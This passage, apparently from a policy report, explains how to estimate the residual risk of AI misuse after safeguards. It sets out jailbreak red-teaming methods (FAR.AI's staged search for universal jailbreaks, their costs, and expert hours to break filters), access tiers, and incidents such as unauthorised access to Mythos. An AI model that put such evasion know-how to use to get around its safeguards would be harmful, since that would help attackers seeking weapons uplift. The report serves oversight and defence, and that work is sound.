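Each entry in the last column is the unguarded figure from one row up, because the attacker has half as much time. The top entry is the unguarded figure for a month and a half.

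With 20 attempts per year, these averages mean about one success every 15 years with no model, one every 2.7 years with the unguarded model and one every 8 years with the guarded one. If a success killed 1,000 people, the expected deaths per year would be 68 with no model, 370 with the unguarded model and 120 with the guarded one. The unguarded model adds 1.51 percentage points to the average chance of success and the guarded model adds 0.26, so the safeguards remove about 83% of the uplift.

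The developer now releases a successor with the same safeguards. Every figure for the model without safeguards doubles, including the one for a month and a half.

| Situation | Average chance of success | Uplift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.34% | none |
| First model, unguarded | 1.85% | 1.51 |
| First model, evasion takes as long as the work | 0.60% | 0.26 |
| Successor, unguarded | 3.70% | 3.36 |
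| Successor, evasion takes as long as the work | 1.20% | 0.86 |
| Successor, evasion takes three times as long as the work | 0.34% | 0 |

The guarded chance of success also doubles, to 1.20%. The uplift that gets through more than triples, because the risk with no model is unchanged and the whole increase therefore counts as uplift. Yet the share of uplift removed falls only from 83% to 74%. A developer that published only this percentage would appear to have done slightly worse, even though the risk it added had more than tripled.

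The last row shows what better safeguards could do. If evading them takes three times as long as the work itself, an attacker who persists for a year gets three months of work done and has a 1% chance, the same as in a year without the model. A six-month attempt leaves a month and a half of work and a 0.2% chance, compared with 0.3% without the model. A three-month attempt leaves about three weeks of work, which the example assumes gives no more than the 0.1% chance available without the model. An attacker who would do better without the model can ignore it, so the calculation uses the no-model figure wherever that is higher. The paper's equations lack this rule, and without it the average would be 0.31% or less, which would wrongly imply that releasing the model made the public safer.

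### What the equations leave out

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the risk model and say that some are false. For example, the risk model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attacker needs. But a more helpful AI model might attract people who would otherwise never have tried. If the first AI model in the example attracted ten more attempts per year, at the same guarded success rate of 0.60%, its uplift would more than double even though its safeguards were no weaker.

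*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the risk in nine cyberattack scenarios into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems of the time than without AI. All four factors contributed to the increase and none dominated, so an analyst who let AI change only the chance of success would miss part of it. The estimates are tentative, as the researchers say, but the direction is plausible, since a tool that saves a criminal time also lets the criminal attack more targets.

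The equations can also account for defences outside the model. A faster medical response to an outbreak would lower *D*, and screening DNA orders would lower the chance of success with or without AI. A regulator could use the same calculation to compare a better filter with better screening, if someone can estimate how each would change the inputs.

The method is harder to apply in fields with many routes to harm. Testers can try only a sample of harmful requests, and the sample has to represent what attackers would ask. For malware, for example, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy to get a model to answer. If testers cannot get past the safeguards on those, they probably cannot on harder ones.

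### When the safeguards fail all at once

Another assumption is that attempts are independent. A universal jailbreak violates this assumption, because once somebody posts one, every attacker can use it. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case. In the simulation, attackers begin their attempts at random times, and while the safeguards hold, each attacker's chance of success grows along the slow, guarded curve. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. Attackers keep the progress they have made and then advance at the speed the unguarded model allows. The researchers repeated the simulation many times and tracked the yearly rate of harm.

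The rate starts to climb quickly but takes months to reach its new level, because an attacker who has just gained unrestricted use of the model still needs time to carry out an attack. In the invented example, successes would rise from 0.12 per year towards 0.37 as new attempts were completed. With the paper's illustrative inputs, the risk crossed the limit three months after the jailbreak. The imagined developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, so it can act before the risk reaches the limit. It would repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

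A developer must keep today's risk under the limit and also show that the risk would still be under the limit a month from now if every safeguard failed today. A model whose risk is well under the limit today could fail the second requirement if its capability without safeguards is high enough for the risk to climb steeply.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, and the three-month figure depends on how long the attack takes. A month would be far too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause mass harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. This gap is serious for cybersecurity, where some attacks take much less time than growing a pathogen.

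The month also starts only when the developer identifies the problem, so slow detection uses up the margin. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse involved contractors rather than the general public, which limits what can be inferred from it about public risk. But a safety case depends on the assumption that the safeguards it describes are switched on, which was false for these users.

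### Limits on risk and limits on capability

The limit in the simulation is a *risk threshold*, the combination of likelihood and severity at which a harm becomes unacceptable. Other dangerous industries have used such thresholds for decades. Under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead.

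Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are the more principled choice because the public cares about harm, and a capability is only a stand-in for it. A dangerously capable model may still add little risk if few people want to misuse it or society is well defended. Risk thresholds also put different dangers in the same units, so a company can avoid accidentally being strict about biology and lax about cyberattacks. Setting the limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

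In the invented example, a regulator might allow each model to add no more than 0.1 successful attacks per year. With the same safeguards, the first model adds 0.05 and passes, while its successor adds 0.17 and fails until its developer makes the safeguards take long enough to evade. If the rule were instead a capability threshold that both models had crossed, both would need stronger safeguards, but the rule would not specify how strong.

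Thresholds worded in terms of capability have also been hard to apply consistently. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared two models released in April 2026 on a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten tries and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High and introduced the safeguards its policy required. The more capable model triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks. (This does not mean that Anthropic released it without precautions, only that its policy did not call for any.)

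In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that if its biology threshold was read literally, many existing models already gave "significant help" towards novel weapons, but that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind. It had updated the threshold by August.

One argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risk well. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might attack. A company under a risk threshold also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes that easier. Another argument is that someone has to choose the acceptable level of risk, which means putting a value on lives. Regulators elsewhere have not agreed on a level. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits ranging from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion across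 industries and countries.

They propose a compromise:

1. A regulator or company decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. Analysts model the paths from a capability to harm, and look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit unless safeguards were in place.
3. That level becomes the capability threshold, paired with safeguards that should bring the risk back under the limit.

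Everyday decisions then depend mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates. The risk estimates inform those decisions but don't determine them, and they can count for more as the methods improve. For instance, crossing a risk threshold might require a company to notify its regulator or to order more tests.

This is sensible advice for a company deciding whether to release a model, but it is less useful to a legislator who wants to know whether a law has worked. The legislator still needs an estimate of residual risk, even a rough one.

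### How much of this is guesswork

Much of the residual risk calculation relies on expert judgement, because nobody has counted how many novices try to build biological weapons in a year or recorded how long they persist. In their model, Clymer and colleagues use expert judgement to estimate the number of attempts, their length, the damage and the chance of success without AI. Multiplying estimates also multiplies their errors, so if the number of attempts and the damage per success are each ten times too high, the calculated risk will be a hundred times too high.

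Anterola and colleagues' calculation shows how limited the current evidence is. They multiply the yearly number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm per successful attack, as Clymer and colleagues do, then add up the results for different kinds of attack. For cyberattacks, they start with an estimated worldwide cost of cybercrime of about $500 billion per year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. All the settings for individual kinds of attack are what they call "author-calibrated priors", meaning starting guesses. They also leave out the benefit of defenders using AI to find and fix weaknesses, so the figure is closer to an upper bound.

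For biology, they decline to give a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. But existing AI tests mostly cover the first stage, information, and parts of the third, enhancing an agent. There are no agreed AI tests for turning an agent into a weapon or delivering it, the stages with the most serious potential consequences. It is also easy to understate the danger by calculating the risk for only one route to a pathogen, because an attacker with several routes needs only one of them to work.

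Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but still think it is better than no model. They handle the uncertainty mainly by erring on the side of caution at every step. The developer hires testers who are better at evading safeguards than a typical novice, lets them attempt the easiest requests first, and picks pessimistic values for whatever it has to guess. The result is meant to be an upper bound, so if it is below the limit, the developer does not need to know the true figure.

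Cautious estimates can also cause false alarms, a problem Clymer and colleagues acknowledge and call "crying wolf". If a developer doubles its best guess for each of three inputs that are multiplied together, the estimate comes out eight times higher. In the invented example, the guarded first model's 0.05 extra successes per year would become about 0.4, four times the imagined regulator's limit. The developer would then have to withhold a model whose best estimate was well within that limit. False alarms burden companies and legitimate users, and people who have experienced several may not act on a real one.

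Another way is to keep the uncertainty visible. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure in which experts give a range for each input instead of a single cautious value. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from those ranges and calculates how the totals are spread. This doesn't make the experts better informed, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can create a false sense of precision. But with a range, a regulator can at least see which decisions depend on the guesses.

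Some conclusions may depend less on the guessed inputs than one would expect. In the cyberattack estimate, replacing the $500 billion starting figure with the bottom of its range, $100 billion, cuts the added harm from $68 billion to about $14 billion. That is still far above the $1 billion reference point that Anterola and colleagues borrow from the California and New York laws, although the comparison is loose because the laws refer to a single incident and the estimate to a year's total. The conclusion that harm from unrestricted public access exceeds the reference point therefore holds even if the starting figure is five times too high. Whether access for vetted customers would be acceptable is much less certain, because that depends on how well the vetting and monitoring work, and the figures for that are also guesses.

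Comparisons over time are also more reliable than absolute levels. The number of attempts per year (*a*) and the harm from each success (*D*) multiply every line of the equations, so they cancel out when an analyst divides one uplift by another. The successor in the invented example has more than three times the remaining uplift of the first model whether there are 20 attempts per year or two, and whether a success kills ten people or 10,000. A regulator can therefore tell whether the risk from one developer's models is rising or falling without estimating these two inputs, which are the hardest to know. The analyst still needs the success curves and the evasion cost, and the comparison fails if the newer model attracts more attackers or makes each attack worse.

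### Do companies say how much risk they accept?

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an April 2025 essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, found that none of the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI stated an acceptable level of residual risk or a plan to put numbers on its estimates. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that is very pessimistic about advanced AI, but it represents the authors' own views. Its criticism was slightly too sweeping, because its own appendix describes OpenAI's policy of the time as stating acceptable risk in words. That policy allowed release only if the risk after mitigation was "medium" or lower.

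They anticipated the objection that any number would be a guess, and replied that a company should publish its guess anyway and update it. They expected outsiders to attack the figure and saw this as a large part of the reason to publish it. This seems right for a number meant to hold a company to account. A developer that calls its safeguards sufficient has already made a judgement about risk, and a number would let others see that judgement.

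The complaint still held at the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. Some gave only a severity, such as xAI's figure of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This sets no limit without a probability, because almost any release carries some tiny chance of disaster. No company set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, or showed in advance that the safeguards it promised at each threshold would keep residual risk within its tolerance. The study graded only written policies, so some companies may do better in private.

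Anthropic has since moved partly in this direction. The 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for published risk reports, with some redactions. In the first report, Anthropic committed to considering its safeguards and security together with the properties of its models. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the August report's coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. He also noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request an outside review of the report, had not done so.

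Anthropic's report rates the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, according to a commentary on the blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misuse for cyberattacks has no rating, although the commentary describes offensive cyber capability as the biggest single reason for changes in the document. So one company now publishes a judgement of the risk that remains after mitigation, which MIRI researchers could not find in 2025. However, both the judgement and the standard for it are expressed in words, not numbers. The standard in Anthropic's policy is a compelling argument that there is "no significant increase" in the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. In the invented example, the guarded successor adds more than three times as much risk as the first model, and its developer could call both risks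 "low".

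## How the protection given by safeguards is measured

A developer that calls its residual risk "low" is relying on its safeguards, which outsiders can test without knowing how many attackers there are or how long they persist. The simplest test is to send a model a list of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. That count is weak evidence of protection, so evaluators now also measure how much time or money it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

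### Why refusal rates say little

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, compared four leading models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). As a baseline, the researchers sent each model 360 harmful requests, undisguised, and repeated each request ten times. They counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave real help. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered none, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15.

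GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused 99.7% of requests, and even Grok 4.5 refused 96%. But when the team attacked the models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, 18 were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro and none were universal against GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate had measured only how the models respond to people who ask openly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) likewise treats ordinary safety and resistance to jailbreaks as separate properties, because two systems can score about the same on one and very differently on the other.

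A success rate for jailbreak attempts is more informative, but it can still mislead. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and a 51% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, since a trick that has failed once will often fail again, so the single-attempt rate alone is not enough to calculate an attacker's chance of success over many attempts.

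Someone trying to make a weapon also needs answers to hundreds of questions, so a lucky success on one of them is of little use. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can use it to ask almost any question in that field. The effort needed to find one is therefore a better guide to the obstacle a serious attacker faces than the effort needed to get a single answer.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to break safeguards by timing its own specialists. The rise from ten minutes to over seven hours, which Davies described in his talk, comes from biological misuse tests on two models released six months apart. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the testers broke the older model with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new jailbreak for the newer one. The effort increased about fortyfold, but the two attacks worked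 about equally well once the testers had them. The report covers models released up to October 2025.

The improvement also did not extend to all kinds of harm. Davies said his team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. Some companies run extra filters that check only for biological misuse, and a filter is easier to build for a subject with few innocent uses. A figure in hours therefore means little unless the type of misuse tested is also reported.

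Davies called time "a pretty rough metric". Each figure comes from one team's search against one model, so luck and experience both affect it. Because the team improves with practice, if it takes seven hours to find a jailbreak in both last year's model and this year's, this year's safeguards are probably stronger. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, but doesn't estimate how much longer. The figure also applies only to whoever finds the jailbreak, not to people who copy it.

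Getting past a model's safeguards matters less if doing so makes its answers much worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks reduced performance on science tests by an average of 33.1% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

### FAR.AI's comparison in dollars

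Timm and colleagues measured cost in dollars instead of expert hours, and ran the same attacks on all four models. They collected common jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and built software that assembled 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

The 360 requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, explosive and cyber threats, and a combined field for radiological and nuclear ones. Each field had 72 requests. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team filtered the attacks in stages:

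1. Try each attack on eight requests per field, and keep it for the fields where it works on at least half.
2. Try the survivors on 24 further requests in those fields, and again keep those that work on at least half.
3. Run the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the field. An attack that succeeds on at least three-quarters of them is a universal jailbreak.

A reply counted as a success only if it addressed the request, complied with it and contained enough of the harmful content the team had listed in advance.

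| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |

The average cost is what the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5, the average was $24 in cybersecurity alone. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack as working in every field, but the technical report uses a looser definition, counting any jailbreak that is universal in at least one of the five fields. The team found no universal jailbreak in biology for any model, and the UK institute had also seen the most progress in that field.

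An attacker needs only one jailbreak, not 63, so an average is an odd measure of what an attacker would pay. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for someone who runs inexpensive tests of attacks, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred requests and stops at the first that works. They also discounted near-copies of the same attack. By this estimate, the cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the field, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with biology again excluded. Cybersecurity was Grok 4.5's cheapest field to break by the average, but it is the most expensive of the four by the second estimate. Grok 4.5 is the easiest model to break by both methods, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the ranking stayed the same under every change the team made to its assumptions.

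These costs are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay. They cover the fees for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which an amateur would not have.

An experienced attacker would do much better than the random search. Of the expert's 500 attacks, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones, even though the expert had not tailored the attacks to either model. The gains were mostly largest where random search had already done well, so skill seems to have made attacks on the same weak points more reliable rather than uncovering new ones. This is encouraging for regulators, because a cheap automated search can find a model's weak points, although it greatly understates their severity.

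### Why "none found" is only a lower bound

For the two models that withstood the attacks, the $14,000 figure is the estimated cost of finding a successful attack. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, then by a standard statistical rule one can be 95% confident that no more than about three in every 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. An attacker picking from the same pool would then expect to test more than 300 before finding one that works.

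The figure therefore depends on how hard the testers looked. Timm and colleagues give the same bound, $14,200, for every model and field where they found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so the bound can't show which of those safeguards is strongest. A larger search that also found nothing would have raised the bound, even if the models were the same.

The bound also holds only for attacks like those FAR.AI ran. The team left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more to run but can be particularly effective against well-defended models. Only weeks before the test, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a cybersecurity jailbreak that has since been fixed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

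The zeros in biology need extra caution because the automated graders missed many real successes. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 replies by hand, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real successes, and a third of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of the successes of every biological attack, even an attack that worked on all 72 requests would have been counted as working on only about 48, short of the 54 it needed. The misses can't have been that uniform, since the same method counted ten universal biological jailbreaks by the expert against the older Grok 4.3, but some biological jailbreaks may still have gone uncounted.

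The comparison of the two Grok versions also shows why results should be broken down by field. Grok 4.5 eliminated all ten of those biological jailbreaks, but in the other four fields it was about as easy to break as its predecessor, or easier. A developer could truthfully report the biological result and leave out the others.

### Proposals for a common standard

FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* with its results. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of the common attack techniques it lists can reliably get serious help from the model with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Some developers already use, and have publicly described, defences that stop these attacks. Meeting the standard does not prove that a model is secure, because testers may have missed attacks that work. Failing it is much clearer evidence of weak safeguards, because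 the developer has left out protection that its competitors have shown to be practical. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

Unlike a ranking, this gives a regulator a minimum standard that developers have no good excuse for missing. But the standard is based on what the industry can already do, rather than directly on the harm a model could cause. As models become more useful to attackers, safeguards that meet the standard could still leave more residual risk than before. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard over time but has not tied it to a level of risk.

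GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers specify how safeguard requirements will tighten as uplift grows within a capability tier. The invented successor model in the risk calculation shows why this is needed, since it could easily have stayed in the first model's tier, with the same required safeguards, despite having more than three times the remaining uplift. Under the proposal, developers would also have to report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge.

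GovAI wants developers to test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and report results separately for each category of biological risk. The results would show how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they do, so that readers could compare companies. FAR.AI notes that, at present, companies usually compare a model with its own predecessor.

The report would also cover each major deployment separately. A company may offer one model through a public chatbot, a paid programming interface and a partner's cloud service, with different safeguards on each. Testers who attack only the chatbot don't learn how well the safeguards on the others work. A single verdict on the model would hide gaps like Anthropic's eleven-month lapse, when its blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic.

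None of this shows how serious a particular jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however widely it works. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a security hole in widely used software. That would have been severe in December 2021, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the hole. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a severity rating for the whole industry. Such a scale would make a count of jailbreaks more meaningful,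 since 18 trivial ones may matter less than a single severe one.

### The cost of refusing harmless requests

GovAI asks developers to report both how well their safeguards stop harmful biology requests and how often they block harmless ones, because a model that refused every request would be impossible to misuse but also useless.

Even a low error rate can affect many people, because nearly all requests are legitimate. Suppose a model receives a million biology requests per day, 100 of them malicious, and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter would turn away about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop at most 100 malicious ones. A stricter filter with a 2% error rate would block another 10,000 legitimate requests, perhaps to catch a handful more malicious ones.

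Anthropic makes this trade-off deliberately. Its cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5 are designed to block clearly harmful requests and those with a high potential for harm. They also block many lower-risk requests and some harmless ones, a buffer that Anthropic calls the "safety margin". The company made this margin wider than it was for earlier models. FAR.AI's attacks contained only harmful requests, so its results can't show how much of the model's resistance came from filtering that also blocks legitimate requests.

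In cybersecurity, false refusals can also increase the risk that safeguards are supposed to reduce. A request to find a weakness in software might come from a criminal or from the person responsible for fixing it. If the model refuses to help the person responsible for the fix, the weakness may stay open to an attacker who uses other tools. A developer that reported only that its safeguards had become harder to evade would leave out this harm.

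Newer benchmarks try to measure both how often models answer harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests while still answering safe ones. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced an index that combines refusals of harmful requests, answers to harmless ones and resistance to common jailbreaks. A combined score is convenient for a customer choosing a model, but a regulator would do better with the separate figures because a developer can improve one by making another worse.

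### What these tests add to the risk calculation

In the equations of Clymer and colleagues, the tests supply *E*, the evasion cost. *E* is the time a typical attacker loses, but experts do the tests, so a regulator still has to convert their results into that measure.

The conversion makes a large difference. The UK institute's experts needed seven hours. If a novice needed 20 times as long, evasion would take 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work. In the invented example from the risk calculation, with linear interpolation between its points, this delay lowers the average chance of success from 1.85% to about 1.54%. The safeguards would remove only about a fifth of the uplift, compared with 83% when evasion took as long as the work itself. The factor of 20 is a guess, but the example shows that a fortyfold improvement in expert hours can still leave a patient attacker with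 most of the benefit of an unguarded model.

A safeguard could be much more effective if attackers had to break it repeatedly. A developer that finds and blocks a jailbreak, or bans the attacker's account, forces the attacker to start the search again. Expert hours and FAR.AI's dollar figures measure the time or money needed to get through once, but not how long an attacker can keep going before the developer notices. GovAI likewise points out that current evaluations mostly test the safeguards on the model itself and leave out much of what access controls and monitoring after release contribute.

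The other inputs have to come from other sources, because jailbreak tests do not estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how long they will persist or how much damage a successful attack would do. The tests also leave out attackers who switch to a weaker model, and they don't measure how much an unguarded model adds to an attacker's chance of success, which requires uplift trials. The imagined legislator knows that testers now need two weeks, but can conclude from this only that *E* has risen.

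## Access: who can reach a dangerous capability

A rule could limit who can use a dangerous capability instead of relying on filters to stop people who would misuse it, because people who cannot use a model cannot evade its safeguards. A regulator could judge the rule by how many people still have access to the capability.

Access is the number of people who can use a given capability on a given date, broken down by who they are and which safeguards they face. Without that breakdown, a hospital's security team would count the same as a ransomware gang, and a user behind strict filters the same as a user with none. The count has to cover every model with the capability, because closing one model changes little if people can get the same help from another.

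### Five levels of access

The table lists the main levels from the most closed to the most open.

| Level | Who can use the capability | Safeguards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | Some or all staff | Internal monitoring and limits on use | A new model still in testing |
| Named partners | Organisations the developer picks | Security requirements for each partner | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
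| Vetted users | Applicants who pass checks | Relaxed filters, stricter account security | GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber |
| Public | Anyone with an account | Full filters | Claude Fable 5 |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Few that the user cannot remove | Moonshot's Kimi models |

The levels are ordered by how hard it is to get access, and a more open level isn't always more dangerous. For example, a vetted customer with relaxed filters can get more dangerous help than a member of the public who faces all the filters.

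A developer can also offer one model at two levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos and the public Claude Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos. A capability test with the safeguards off would give both the same score.

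Theft moves a capability to a more open level of access without the developer choosing to release it. A thief who copies a model's weights has, in effect, an open-weight model. If the thief posts the weights online, anyone can download them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls the deliberate release of weights irreversible, and a leak is irreversible too.

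Anthropic treats both the theft of model weights and ordinary use of its products as routes to catastrophe. Its policy recommends that the whole industry guard against opportunistic thieves once a model can help novices make known biological or chemical weapons. For models that could replace scarce experts on novel weapons, it suggests security roughly at Level 4 of the five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations unilaterally. A regulator who counts only a developer's authorised staff would miss outsiders who could break in and the risk that dishonest staff could take a copy out.

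### The limited releases of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and fix security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Amazon's cloud customers could use the model only if their organisation was on an initial allow-list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). The first group had roughly 50 partners, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced on 2 June that about 150 more, in over 15 countries, would join once they met the company's security requirements.

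The restriction failed in a small way on the first day, 7 April. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that a handful of people in a private Discord chat started using the model that day. One of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. They reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but they still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the incident had affected its own systems.

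The group used the model without authorisation on someone else's computers but did not steal the weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off. A count of allow-listed organisations would not have revealed this use. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A regulator should therefore count the people with access, including contractors, as well as the organisations.

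OpenAI has built its restrictions mainly around vetting. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access to the same family of models. In its example, a user asks for a working attack on a published software flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers defensive help. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the attack but refuses to run it against a live target. A smaller group of customers uses GPT-5.5-Cyber, which does run the attack, for authorised work such as penetration testing.

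OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. It required stronger login security from people with the most permissive access, because anyone who steals an approved account gets its privileges. OpenAI explained who could qualify but did not say how many people had, and outsiders cannot know the number unless the company publishes it.

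On 5 November, OpenAI announced a stronger successor. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported that only a few approved customers could use it at first because of concern about misuse.

Later that month, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause is separate from the six-week delay in pretraining. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model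 further and strengthened its monitoring. The pause stops access to newer capabilities from growing, but neither step removes a model that the public already has. Outsiders can easily see whether the pause is still in force, but they would need a published standard for the classifiers to judge whether Anthropic is right to end it.

### When a government restricts access

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Hundreds of millions of people had been able to use Fable 5.

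Access returned in stages. Around 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure in the US reportedly got Mythos 5 back first (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would be available worldwide the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

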